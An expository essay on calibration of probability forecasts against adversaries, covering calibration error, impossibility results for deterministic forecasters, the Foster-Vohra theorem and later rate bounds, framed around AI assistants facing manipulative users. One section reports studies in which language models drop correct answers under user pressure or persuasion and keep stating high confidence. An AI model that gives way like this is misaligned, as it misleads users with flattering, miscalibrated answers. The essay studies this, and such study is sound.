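# Can an AI system stay calibrated against an adversarial interlocutor?

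## What would it mean to stay calibrated against an adversary?

A probability forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. Statisticians have long used calibration to judge weather forecasts, because it takes many 60% forecasts to tell whether they are right. Machine-learning researchers adopted it because their models routinely produce probabilities, such as the chance of a disease, the chance of a click or, with a language model, the chance that the answer it has just given is correct. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the field, presents calibration as one answer to the question of how to interpret such probabilities.

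Calibration is useful in practice because a stranger can rely on the forecast. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, imagine a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar city and hears that the chance of rain is 75%. If the local forecaster is calibrated, the traveller can apply a private rule, such as taking an umbrella when the chance is above 70%, without knowing how past forecasts there fared.

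An adversary wants to make the stated probabilities differ from the actual frequencies. For an AI assistant, the obvious candidate is a manipulative user.

### Counting the error

Suppose an assistant answers fifteen questions, stating 70% confidence in ten of its answers and 90% in the other five. Somebody then checks the answers.

| Stated probability | Answers | Sum of forecasts | Correct answers | Gap |
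|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| All | 15 | 11.5 | 9 | 2.5 |

At 70% the assistant should have had seven right and had six. At 90% it should have had four and a half right and had three. The calibration error is the sum of the two gaps, 2.5. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^{2/3} Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, write it like this:

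$$\text{calerr}(T) = \sum_{p} \left| m_T(p) - p \cdot n_T(p) \right|$$

Here T is the number of forecasts made and checked, n_T(p) is how many times the forecaster stated the probability p, and m_T(p) is how many of those times the event happened. For the table this gives |6 − 0.7 × 10| + |3 − 0.9 × 5| = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

Taking absolute values keeps an error at one stated probability from cancelling an error at another. If eight of the 70% answers had been correct instead of six, the assistant would have been underconfident at 70% and overconfident at 90%. It would have had 11 correct answers in total, close to the 11.5 that its forecasts implied, but its calibration error would still have been 2.5.

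Five answers given at 90% confidence can never be correct at exactly that rate, since nobody can get four and a half answers right. Chance adds more error. If you toss a fair coin 100 times and forecast heads at 50% each time, the number of heads will typically miss 50 by about 4. The forecasts then have a calibration error of about 4, even though no forecasts of a fair coin could be better. With 10,000 tosses, the number of heads will typically miss 5,000 by about 40.

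The average error per toss nevertheless fell from 0.04 to 0.004. Theorists usually quote the cumulative error and ask how fast it grows with T. If it grows more slowly than T, the average error goes to zero, which is what they mean by calibration in the long run. Researchers who test language models usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is an average. They first sort the stated confidences into bins, such as 70% to 80%, because a model may not repeat any exact figure often enough to check it. However, *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) uses "ECE" for the cumulative sum, so the record in the table could have an ECE of 2.5 in one paper and, with one bin for each stated probability, 0.17 in another.

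### Calibrated forecasters who know nothing

A forecaster can be calibrated without being accurate. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates this with two rain forecasters in a place where it rains every odd day and stays dry every even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while the other says 50% every day. Only the first helps someone choose a dry day for a picnic, but both have a calibration error of zero after any even number of days. It rained every time the forecast was 100%, never when it was 0%, and half the time when it was 50%.

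A different measure, the Brier score, distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. The forecaster who knows the pattern scores 0, which is perfect. The one who always says 50% scores 0.25, because every forecast is off by 0.5.

Foster and Hart add a variant that I find more telling than the original pair.

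A third forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. This forecaster is badly calibrated, because it always rains when the forecast is 75% and never when it is 25%, which gives an average calibration error of 0.25. But the Brier score is 0.0625, a quarter of the score of the calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day, and the miscalibrated forecasts are more useful for planning a picnic.

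So a guarantee of calibration, even a very strong one, leaves open whether the forecasts carry any information.

### The forecasting game

Theorists study calibration against an adversary as a game of T rounds. In each round, the forecaster picks a probability and the adversary picks the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They choose simultaneously, so neither knows the other's current choice, but each sees it before the next round. Both may randomize their choices and base them on everything that happened in earlier rounds.

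Foster and Hart call this opponent a "rain-maker". Imagining one removes the need for assumptions about how the weather behaves, because a method that stays calibrated against an opponent who picks rain or sunshine to defeat it also stays calibrated against ordinary weather and against a climate that changes halfway through. Without the opponent, the problem is close to trivial. Gopalan and Hu point out that if all cases come from one fixed population, a forecaster who always states the population average is calibrated. Against a rain-maker, there is no fixed average to state, because the frequency of rain can change at any moment.

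A forecasting method is calibrated against an adversary if its expected calibration error grows more slowly than T, even against the adversary who does it the most damage. The method may include coin flips, and the expectation averages over the coin flips on both sides. The forecaster commits to the method first, so the adversary may know everything about it except the result of the current coin flip. No deterministic method can give this guarantee, because the adversary can work out each forecast in advance.

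An adaptive adversary chooses each outcome based on past forecasts. Suppose an assistant has stated 80% ten times and seven of the events happened, one fewer than the forecasts implied. An adaptive adversary who expects another 80% will make the next event fail, which widens the gap from 1 to 1.8. A success would have narrowed it to 0.8. An oblivious adversary fixes all the outcomes before the first forecast, so it can't respond to the assistant's errors.

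Every oblivious adversary is a special case of an adaptive one, so a method that withstands all adaptive adversaries also withstands oblivious ones. An impossibility result is more surprising when the adversary is oblivious, because that adversary never reacts. Dagan and colleagues constructed an oblivious adversary who forces an error that grows faster than the coin-toss noise described above. An oblivious adversary must fix the outcomes in advance but can still know a great deal about the forecaster. Ji and Gu's oblivious adversary, which targets a more forgiving measure of error, simulates the forecaster's method before the game and writes down a sequence of outcomes on which the method will do badly.

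### Four powers of an interlocutor

The adversary in this game only decides what happens. A person talking with an assistant may be able to do that and also see the forecast before acting, choose the questions, and choose the evidence and pressure the assistant faces.

Users often ask about outcomes they control. Someone who asks "will I finish by Friday?" largely decides the answer. The same is true of a chief executive when other people forecast what he or she will say. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reported that users of the betting platforms Kalshi and Polymarket had wagered on which words would come up in an October 2025 earnings call of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading out the list "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." The market on those words was worth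 $84,000.

Calibration is harder when the person who controls the outcome hears the forecast first. A user asks how likely they are to go to the gym tonight, hears 80%, and stays at home to prove the assistant wrong. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, give the general strategy, which is to make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. An event forecast at 40% then always happens and one forecast at 70% never does, so the average calibration error is at least 0.5 whatever the forecaster says. The adversary can't do this in the simultaneous game. A forecast can also change its own outcome when nobody is trying to prove it wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the example of a heart disease prediction that influences treatment and behaviour, and through them the likelihood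 of the disease.

A user who can't influence the facts can still choose the questions. Suppose an assistant has given 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and 800 were correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. Fifty of those answers were about local tax rules, and only 25 of the fifty were correct. A user who notices this and asks only about local tax rules will get answers given at 80% confidence that are right half the time. Gopalan and Hu describe the same weakness in medicine, where a predictor of disease risk can be calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated for patients with a particular medical history, because they are too few to show up in the overall figure. The standard response is multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups at once.

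The adversary's remaining power is to influence what the forecaster sees and hears. A user who wants a favourable verdict on a used car might upload three glowing reviews and leave out the recall notice. Another might simply insist that the assistant is wrong. According to *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a language model that is firmly told its answer is wrong will often apologise and adopt the user's view, even when the original answer was correct. The literature review in *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) lists models that changed their stance after a single challenge and others that did so under pressure over many turns, especially when the user cited a source or offered detailed but incorrect reasoning. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also cites experiments in which models first answered correctly, then accepted misinformation after a persuasive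 conversation.

An assistant can give way under pressure and still be calibrated. Suppose it abandons a correct answer and puts 40% confidence in the new one. If 40% of the answers it adopts under pressure are right, it is still calibrated, though less accurate than before. Calibration fails when its stated confidence doesn't change with its accuracy, for instance when it adopts the user's mistaken view and still states 90% confidence. An experimenter who counts only changed answers will miss this difference, which is a reason to measure calibration error at each turn of a conversation, as *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) does.

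Most theorems about adversarial calibration concern an adversary who controls the outcome. Most attacks on assistants use the choice of questions, evidence or pressure and leave the facts unchanged, as when a user argues that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The forecasting game doesn't include such arguments. A method that uses only its own record of forecasts and outcomes is immune to persuasion, but Foster and Hart observe in *Calibeating* that a forecaster who relies on such a method has to ignore any expert knowledge he has. An assistant is useful largely because it takes in what the user tells it, but this also exposes it to evidence an adversary has selected.

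## Why does a predictable forecaster fail, and how does randomising help?

The contrarian adversary makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise. A deterministic forecaster always gives the same forecast after the same history, so this strategy works against it even when both sides move at the same time.

Suppose the forecaster says 30% on ten days. It rains on all ten, when it should have rained on three, so the gap is 7. If the forecaster says 80% on ten other days, it never rains, and the gap there is 8. The errors at any one stated probability all have the same sign, so they can't cancel. A probability p below 1/2 leaves a gap of (1 − p) × n_T(p), where n_T(p) is again the number of times the forecaster stated it. A probability of 1/2 or more leaves a gap of p × n_T(p). Either way, the gap is at least half of n_T(p). Adding up over all stated probabilities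 gives

$$\text{calerr}(T) \;\ge\; \sum_p \tfrac{1}{2}\, n_T(p) \;=\; \tfrac{T}{2}$$

so the average error never drops below 0.5. Someone who says 50% every day can't do worse than that, because each forecast is off by exactly 0.5 whatever the weather. In the worst case, then, no deterministic method beats saying 50% every day.

Learning from the past doesn't help either. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, describes a forecaster who has seen r rainy days out of n and puts the chance of rain tomorrow at (r + 1)/(n + 2). The first forecast is 1/2, so the contrarian keeps the day dry. The next is 1/3, so it rains. The forecasts continue with 1/2 (dry), 2/5 (wet), 1/2 (dry) and 3/7 (wet). The weather alternates forever, and the forecasts approach 50%, the true frequency of rain. Anyone who pooled all the forecasts between 45% and 55% would find almost nothing wrong, even though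 every day with a forecast of exactly 50% is dry and every day with a lower forecast is wet.

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves that no predictable forecaster can be sure of staying calibrated, using an adversary who controls only the chance of rain. When the forecast is 70%, for example, this adversary makes it rain with probability 30%, so in the long run it rains on 30% of those days. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) describes a contrarian adversary and credits the impossibility result jointly to Oakes and to Dawid's published comment on Oakes's paper.

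### The Bayesian who expects to be calibrated

Three years before Oakes's paper, Dawid had proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated. Oakes wrote about priors because this result seems to contradict his own. Dawid's Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible sequences of weather, and forecasts each day by conditioning on everything that has happened so far. He is coherent if his probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can sell him a combination of bets that is certain to lose money.

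You can check such a forecaster on a test set of days. You may choose the days as you go along and by any rule, such as all days with a forecast near 30% or all days that follow a wet day. But you must decide whether to include each day before you know its weather. By Dawid's theorem, if the test set goes on forever, the gap between the proportion of rainy days in the set and the average forecast for the set shrinks to zero with probability one.

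That probability comes from the forecaster's own prior. Each forecast is what the prior implies given the past, so he thinks his errors are as likely to average out as those of someone who forecasts a fair coin at 50%.

Dawid thought the theorem had destructive implications for the theory of coherence. In his example, a forecaster names a temperature each day that he considers equally likely to be too high or too low, but over many days the actual temperature is higher 80% of the time. Most people would start naming higher temperatures. But each figure was already the forecaster's honest view given his record so far, so according to his prior the 80% is a fluke. If he corrects for it anyway, he contradicts the prior and is incoherent. Dawid concluded that a coherent forecaster of this kind must dismiss the possibility that he is miscalibrated, however strong the evidence. The conflict would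 disappear if some prior were calibrated on every possible sequence. Dawid considered this "doubtful although not impossible", but Oakes showed that it is impossible.

The two theorems are compatible because they use different probabilities. In each round, the contrarian picks the outcome to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most 1/2. The forecaster's prior therefore gives the first n outcomes together a probability of at most $(1/2)^n$, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds and zero in the limit. Dawid's theorem allows the forecaster to fail on a set of sequences to which his prior gives probability zero, and the contrarian always picks a sequence from that set. The theorem is therefore reassuring when the outcomes don't depend on the forecast, as with weather, but it gives no assurance against an opponent who knows the forecaster's prior.

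Any method that fixes a forecast for every possible history also defines a probability for every sequence. Every deterministic method therefore behaves like a Bayesian forecaster with some prior, so using a non-Bayesian one does not avoid the problem.

Belot argues that the failures are also common. However well a forecaster has done so far, a long enough run of contrarian weather will push its average error past 0.25, either on the days with forecasts of 50% or more or on the days with lower ones, and this can happen again and again. From this Belot shows that the sequences on which a given method fails are "typical" in the topological sense, and asks whether it can be rational for Bayesians to be certain of their own calibration. Topological typicality is a weak reason to expect failure, though. By the same standard, sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads settles at one half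 are atypical, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. The contrarian is a more serious worry, because a real opponent could carry out its strategy.

### The Foster-Vohra theorem

The contrarian needs to know which side of 50% the forecast will fall on. A forecaster can hide this by choosing at random between two forecasts. The contrarian may know that the forecast will be 30% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6, but has to choose the weather without knowing which it will be.

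Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that this is enough. Their theorem, published in 1998, is the founding result of the subject. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, states it for an arbitrary tolerance ε, such as 0.01. For every ε above zero, there is a randomised forecasting method whose average calibration error is below ε once T is large enough, whatever the outcomes. In terms of expected error against the worst adversary,

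$$\max_{\text{adversaries}} \; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{calerr}(T)\big]}{T} \;\le\; \varepsilon \quad \text{for all sufficiently large } T.$$

Anyone can get this guarantee without knowing anything about the weather, so Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* that a good calibration score can't identify an expert.

### Hart's proof by changing the order of play

Foster recalls that the first proof he and Vohra found was very long. In 1995 the game theorist Sergiu Hart gave them a much shorter one, which he later wrote up formally in *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022). The shorter proof uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

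Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the minimax theorem. If your opponent has to announce in advance how often they will play each move, you can always find a reply that at least breaks even on average. The theorem implies that you also have a single strategy that at least breaks even on average against every opponent, even if nobody announces anything. That strategy is to play each move a third of the time. In general, having a good reply to each strategy doesn't guarantee that one reply works against all of them. Von Neumann proved that it does in finite zero-sum games, as long as the players may randomise.

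Hart applies this to the forecasting game, where the adversary wants a large calibration error and the forecaster wants a small one. Hart makes the game finite by fixing the number of rounds T and allowing the forecaster only m evenly spaced probabilities between 0 and 1.

The forecaster's job becomes much easier if the adversary has to reveal his whole strategy first. For every possible history, he must give the probability with which he will make the event happen next. Before each round, the forecaster could then look up the probability for the history so far and state it as her forecast.

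The forecaster rounds the adversary's probability to the nearest of her m permitted values, so that many rounds share a forecast and their errors can cancel. If she stated the probability exactly, the adversary could use a slightly different one in every round, such as 50.01%, then 50.02%, then 50.03%. Each forecast would then occur only once, and a single outcome always leaves a gap of about 0.5 from a forecast near 50%. These gaps would add up to about T/2, as bad as before, even though every forecast equalled the true probability.

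Rounding also adds error. It shifts each forecast by at most about 1/m, which adds up to at most about T/m over the whole game.

The remaining error is noise. If the forecaster states some value k times, the number of times the event happens will typically differ from what the adversary's probabilities imply by about √k. The adversary can adjust his probabilities in the light of past luck, but he can't control the luck itself, because each outcome still deviates from its announced probability by zero on average. The total noise is largest when the forecaster uses all m values equally often. Then k is T/m, and the m values together contribute about

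$$m \times \sqrt{T/m} = \sqrt{mT}.$$

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but spreads the outcomes over more values, which leaves less room for cancellation. For a million forecasts, with constants set aside, the two costs look like this:

| Permitted values (m) | Rounding (T/m) | Noise (√(mT)) | Total error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3,162 | 103,162 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.020 |
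| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 32,623 | 0.033 |

The two sources of error are equal when T/m = √(mT), which means m³ = T, or $m = T^{1/3}$. Each then contributes $T^{2/3}$. For a million forecasts, that gives 100 permitted values and an error of 10,000 from each source. The total is 20,000, or an average of about 0.02 per forecast.

The constants in Hart's version are a little better. Rounding to the nearest value adds an error of at most half a step, and coin-toss noise is at most half of √k. With steps of 0.01 and a million forecasts, each source contributes at most 0.005 to the average error, for a total of at most 0.01. In general, N³ forecasts are enough for an average error of at most 1/N, so a billion are enough for 0.001.

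So far, the forecaster has known the adversary's strategy in advance. For every strategy the adversary might announce, she has a reply that keeps the expected error to order $T^{2/3}$. By the minimax theorem, she also has a single randomised strategy that achieves the same bound against every adversary, even if she doesn't know their strategy in advance. She can therefore commit first, as the forecasting game requires, and still achieve the bound under the order of play in which the contrarian defeated every deterministic forecaster.

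*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, a 2026 paper on a stronger kind of calibration, uses the same reasoning to explain where the rate $T^{2/3}$ comes from. It also points out that this reasoning does not show that rounding the true probability is the forecaster's best reply. She might do better by deliberately stating a different probability, so that new errors cancel old ones, and later methods have achieved rates slightly below $T^{2/3}$.

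The proof shows that a good forecasting strategy exists, but not how to find it. In principle, a forecaster could find one by solving the finite game. But even with ten rounds and two permitted forecasts, the adversary has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic plans, a number with 308 digits, because each plan must specify an outcome for every sequence of forecasts he might see. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) describes the minimax step as mainly an existence argument, not a practical algorithm.

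### A rule the forecaster can follow

Foster's 1999 paper gives a rule that takes a few lines of arithmetic per round. It relies on a theorem David Blackwell proved in 1956 about games with several scores at once. Blackwell showed that a player can drive all the average scores to zero or below if, wherever the averages currently stand, the player has a random choice that doesn't push them further from that target on average, whatever the opponent does. In Foster's rule, the scores are the calibration errors at the different stated probabilities.

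Foster divides the range from 0 to 100% into m equal intervals and lets the forecaster state only their midpoints. With five intervals, the permitted forecasts are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A forecast is in order if the event's frequency when the forecaster has used it lies inside its interval, which for 30% runs from 20% to 40%. A forecast that the forecaster has not yet used also counts as in order.

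If any forecast has been calibrated so far, the forecaster gives it. Otherwise, she looks for two neighbouring forecasts where the event has happened too often when she gave the lower one and too rarely when she gave the higher one. She then picks one of the two at random.

Such neighbours always exist if every forecast is out of order. The event must then have happened too often at the lowest forecast, because its interval starts at zero, and too rarely at the highest, because its interval ends at one. So some forecast at which the event happened too often must be directly below one at which it happened too rarely.

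To set the odds, measure both errors from the boundary between the two intervals. Let E be the excess at the lower forecast, which is the number of times the event happened beyond what the boundary frequency would give. Let S be the shortfall at the higher forecast, measured the same way. Then

$$P(\text{higher}) = \frac{E}{E+S}, \qquad P(\text{lower}) = \frac{S}{E+S}.$$

The forecast with the smaller error gets the larger probability.

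Against the contrarian, the forecaster tries each value once in the first five rounds, starting at 10%. She doesn't need to randomise yet, so the contrarian knows each forecast in advance and makes it wrong. It rains after 10% and 30% and stays dry after 50%, 70% and 90%. The gaps are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which add up to a calibration error of 3.7.

Now no forecast is in order, and the error changes sign between 30% and 50%, whose intervals meet at 40%. The forecaster has said 30% on one day, and it rained. At a frequency of 40%, one day would count for 0.4 rainy days, so E is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The forecaster has also said 50% on one day, and it stayed dry, so S is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4. The forecaster therefore says 50% with probability 0.6 and 30% with probability 0.4.

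The adversary knows these odds. Suppose he always tries to make the likelier forecast wrong, and picks rain when the odds are even. With one possible series of draws, the next five rounds look like this:

| Round | Chance of 30% | Chance of 50% | Weather | Forecast drawn | E afterwards | S afterwards | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | dry | 50% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
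| 7 | 0.57 | 0.43 | rain | 30% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | dry | 30% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | rain | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | dry | 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

The adversary guesses right in rounds 6, 7 and 10, and the calibration error grows each time. In rounds 8 and 9 he guesses wrong, and the weather he chose to spoil one forecast improves the record of the other. Over the five rounds the total error rises by only 0.9, so the average per round falls from 0.74 to 0.46. Any deterministic forecaster would have averaged at least 0.5. The forecasts of 10%, 70% and 90% keep their old gaps, 2.5 in total, but the forecaster has stopped using them, so these gaps add less to the average with each round.

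The odds are chosen so that the adversary gains nothing, to a first approximation, from picking one kind of weather over the other. Round 6 shows why. If it rains, there is a probability of 0.6 that the forecast is 50%, in which case the shortfall of 0.4 shrinks by 0.6. There is a probability of 0.4 that the forecast is 30%, in which case the excess of 0.6 grows by 0.6. Weight each change by its probability and by the size of the existing error:

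$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.144 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.144.$$

The expected improvement and the expected damage are equal. On a dry day, the errors move by 0.4 in the opposite directions, and both products are 0.096.

Tracking the squares of the errors explains why the odds are weighted by existing error. When an error x changes by s, its square changes by 2xs + s². The odds make the 2xs terms cancel on average, leaving only s², which is at most 1 per round. After T rounds the squared errors therefore add up to at most about T, so the m errors themselves add up to at most about √(mT), the same as the noise term in Hart's proof. The width of the intervals adds at most T/(2m). With m near $T^{1/3}$, the total is again of order $T^{2/3}$, and this rule is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet.

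With only five permitted forecasts, the average error would eventually fall to about 0.1 or less, since a frequency inside an interval can still be 0.1 away from the midpoint. A longer game justifies a finer grid. The randomisation then becomes almost unnoticeable, because the forecaster only ever chooses at random between neighbouring values. With 100 intervals, she might choose between 69.5% and 70.5%. In Foster's words, the randomisation "only hides the last digit of the forecast", a digit that hardly matters to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

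Foster and Hart later simplified the rule further. Their forecaster uses the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and compares frequencies directly with those values instead of with intervals. If a value has a past error of zero, she states it. Otherwise, she randomises between neighbouring values whose errors have opposite signs. Her average error in the long run is at most 1/(2N). No rule on that grid can guarantee less, because an adversary can make it rain with probability 1/(2N), halfway between the two lowest permitted forecasts.

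They suggest calling the procedure "backcasting" because the forecaster chooses each forecast to repair her past record, not to predict what comes next. In both Foster's rule and theirs, she consults only that record. Dawid's Bayesian refuses to correct his forecasts this way when he treats his 80% as bad luck. Backcasting can work against an opponent who decides tomorrow's weather because it makes no claim about what that weather will be.

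### Hidden draws and revealed outcomes

The guarantee depends on the adversary fixing the outcome before he learns which forecast was drawn. In round 6, an adversary who saw the forecast first would keep the day dry after 50% and make it rain after 30%. The error would grow either way, and over time he would push the average back to at least 0.5. Randomising doesn't help against an opponent who sees the number before acting, as Belot also notes. The user who skips the gym to prove the assistant wrong has that advantage, so calibration against such a user has to take a weaker form.

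The forecaster also has to learn the outcomes. E and S are both counts of past outcomes, and without those counts she can't tell which forecasts have been too high. Suppose she stopped learning the outcomes after the first five rounds. She would go on saying 50% with probability 0.6 and 30% with probability 0.4, and the adversary could make it rain every day. The gap would be 0.5 on 60% of the days and 0.7 on the other 40%, for an average error of 0.58, which is worse than if she said 50% every day. An assistant that never learns whether its answers were right has the same problem.

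## How fast can the calibration error shrink?

Foster's rule and Hart's minimax proof both guarantee a calibration error of at most order $T^{2/3}$. For more than two decades nobody knew whether another forecaster could do better, and the best possible rate is still unknown. Researchers have narrowed it down by proving upper bounds, which are error levels that some forecaster can stay below whatever the adversary does, and lower bounds, which are error levels that some adversary can force on every forecaster.

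### The coin-toss bound and why it is hard to beat

The simplest lower bound comes from an adversary who tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether it rains. A forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration error of about 400 after a million days, and she can't do better by varying her forecasts. If she alternated between 49% and 51%, it would still rain on about half the days she gave each forecast, so each would add about 5,000 to her error. The error from always saying 50% grows in proportion to √T, so no method can guarantee slower growth.

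An adversary can cause an honest forecaster more calibration error by changing the chance of rain. Suppose it is 1% for the first 10,000 days, 2% for the next 10,000, and so on up to 100%. A forecaster who states the true chance each day uses 100 different forecasts, and her calibration errors add up to about 3,100. With more stretches in longer games, this total grows as fast as $T^{2/3}$.

But a forecaster can be calibrated without stating her true beliefs, and a lower bound has to hold even if she knows the adversary's plan. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, point out that she could state the average, 50.5%, on all million days. Her error would be about 330, which is less than it would be against the fair coin.

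The forecaster can also repair old errors. Suppose she says 50% on 300 coin-toss days and it rains on only 140 of them, ten too few. The adversary then makes it rain every day for a while. She knows this, but keeps saying 50% for the first 20 wet days. Each adds half a rainy day more than her forecast implied, so together they close the gap of ten.

Qiao and Valiant found a counter to each trick. They call the first counter early stopping. If a forecaster says 50.5% from the start, then 250,000 days into the plan her forecasts imply 126,250 rainy days, but it has rained on only about 32,500. The adversary can abandon the plan there and keep every remaining day dry, so the gap of almost 94,000 only grows. If some of her forecasts are too high and others too low, he repeats whichever outcome adds to the larger group of errors, which preserves at least half the total error.

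The adversary uses sidestepping to keep the forecaster from repairing her errors. If it has rained too often on the 50% days, he raises the chance of rain to 75%, so forecasting 50% again would add to the excess. If it has rained too rarely, he lowers the chance to 25%. He continues in the same way, moving from 75% to either 62.5% or 87.5%. Each move halves the remaining range. In a game of a million days, about 20 moves leave a range one millionth wide, which the forecaster can cover with a single forecast. To continue for longer, he has to return to earlier ranges, which lets her repair some of her errors, so he needs to know how many he can preserve.

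### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant turned this question into a board game. The board is a row of empty cells, each standing for a narrow range of probabilities, with low probabilities on the left. In each round, one player, the pointer, acts for the adversary and picks an empty cell. The other, the labeller, acts for the forecaster and puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus means it has rained more often than forecast on days with forecasts in that range, and a minus means it has rained less often.

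A plus disappears if the pointer later picks any cell to its left, because a lower chance of rain lets the forecaster reduce the excess. A minus disappears if the pointer later picks any cell to its right. The pointer wants to maximize the number of surviving signs, and the labeller wants to minimize it.

With seven cells and three rounds, the pointer can save every sign by always picking the middle of the safe range:

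| Round | Pointer picks | Labeller places | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 4 | + | · · · + · · · |
| 2 | Cell 6 | − | · · · + · − · |
| 3 | Cell 5 | + | · · · + + − · |

The pointer must stay to the right of the plus in cell 4 to keep it. Picking cell 2 in the second round would have removed it. He must also stay to the left of the minus in cell 6, so only cell 5 is safe. If the first sign had been a minus, he would have picked cell 2 instead of cell 6, with the same result.

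This is sidestepping again, and it uses up the board's cells just as quickly. Saving eight signs takes 255 cells, and saving 20 takes about a million.

The pointer does better if he accepts losing some signs. Suppose the board has 255 blocks of 255 cells each. He plays eight rounds inside one block and saves all eight signs. At least four of them are the same, so he treats the whole block as a single cell with that sign and uses the same halving rule to choose the next block. His later moves can't remove the signs that match their block's. He visits eight blocks and keeps at least four signs in each of the first seven and all eight in the last, for a total of at least 36. The halving rule alone would save 15 signs on a board of that size.

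### From surviving signs to a lower bound

To use a game with n cells, s rounds and q surviving signs, the adversary plays each round as a stretch of T/s days. On those days, the chance of rain stays at the value belonging to the chosen cell. If the forecaster is roughly honest, luck leaves her with an error of about √(T/s), and its direction decides which sign goes on the board. She can't repair the error if the sign survives. If she is dishonest for much of the stretch, her forecasts miss by at least about 1/n a day. That adds up to about T/(ns), which the adversary preserves by early stopping. With constants set aside, he can therefore force an error of

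$$\min\left\{\, q\,\sqrt{T/s}\,,\;\; \frac{T}{n s} \,\right\}.$$

The pointer can nest blocks inside larger blocks as often as he likes. Each extra level multiplies n by 255, s by 8 and the guaranteed number of survivors by 4.5. The two terms stay equal if each level also makes the game about 10.5 million times as long, and the error then becomes about 5,160 times as large. Since 5,160 is about 10.5 million to the power 0.528, the adversary forces an error of order $T^{0.528}$. Nobody had previously proved a lower bound above √T.

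### Reusing the cells

Dagan and colleagues showed that the game can also produce better forecasters. They changed two rules so that the pointer may return to a cell after its sign is gone, and the labeller may choose which of the removable signs to delete. As before, when the pointer picks a cell, the labeller may delete minuses to its left and pluses to its right. On the final board above, if the pointer picked cell 7, the labeller could delete the minus in cell 6, and the pointer could then use cell 6 again.

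A forecaster can use a good labelling strategy to decide whether to forecast slightly above or below the true chance of rain. As in Hart's proof, we first assume that she knows this chance each day, and the minimax theorem later removes that assumption. Suppose the chance is 62%, which belongs to an empty cell. Hart's forecaster would round it to the nearest permitted value. This forecaster asks the labeller for a sign, then says perhaps 60% for a plus and 64% for a minus. If she says 60% on 10,000 such days, it will rain about 200 times more than her forecasts implied. Luck would typically change that figure by only about 40, so the labeller's choice decides the direction of the error.

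Later the chance of rain falls to 55%. The forecaster says 60% again, which reduces the excess by 0.05 a day on average and eliminates it after about 4,000 days. Only the errors belonging to surviving signs remain. Because she reuses old forecasts, she also makes fewer different ones than Hart's forecaster, which reduces the noise.

The adversary may return to 62% before she has repaired the error there. If she kept saying 60%, the excess would keep growing while the board still showed a single plus. She therefore caps the error in each cell and switches to another copy of the game when a cell reaches its cap. She runs about (log T)² copies, with cells of different widths.

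The labelling strategy repeatedly halves the board, down to single cells. A pointer who keeps switching between the halves loses signs quickly, since every move to the left half removes the pluses on the right and every move to the right half removes the minuses on the left. If he instead finishes with the left half and then stays on the right, he still loses the minuses on the left when he crosses over. From then on the labeller favours minuses, which replace some of the lost ones, so fewer pluses build up. She can't know which crossing will be the last, so she guesses how long each phase will run and restarts with a longer guess when she is wrong.

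She reduces the number of signs by only a small fraction at each scale, but the reductions compound. If she cut the number by 1% at every halving, she would end with about 10% fewer signs on a board of 1,024 cells and 18% fewer on a board of a million. Dagan and colleagues proved that on n cells over n rounds she can keep the number of surviving signs to order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some ε above zero. The forecaster who follows her has an error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$. This was the first improvement on $T^{2/3}$, but the proof gave no value for ε.

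Conversely, if the pointer could always save a fixed share of n signs, no forecaster could beat $T^{2/3}$ by more than logarithmic factors.

### A plan fixed in advance

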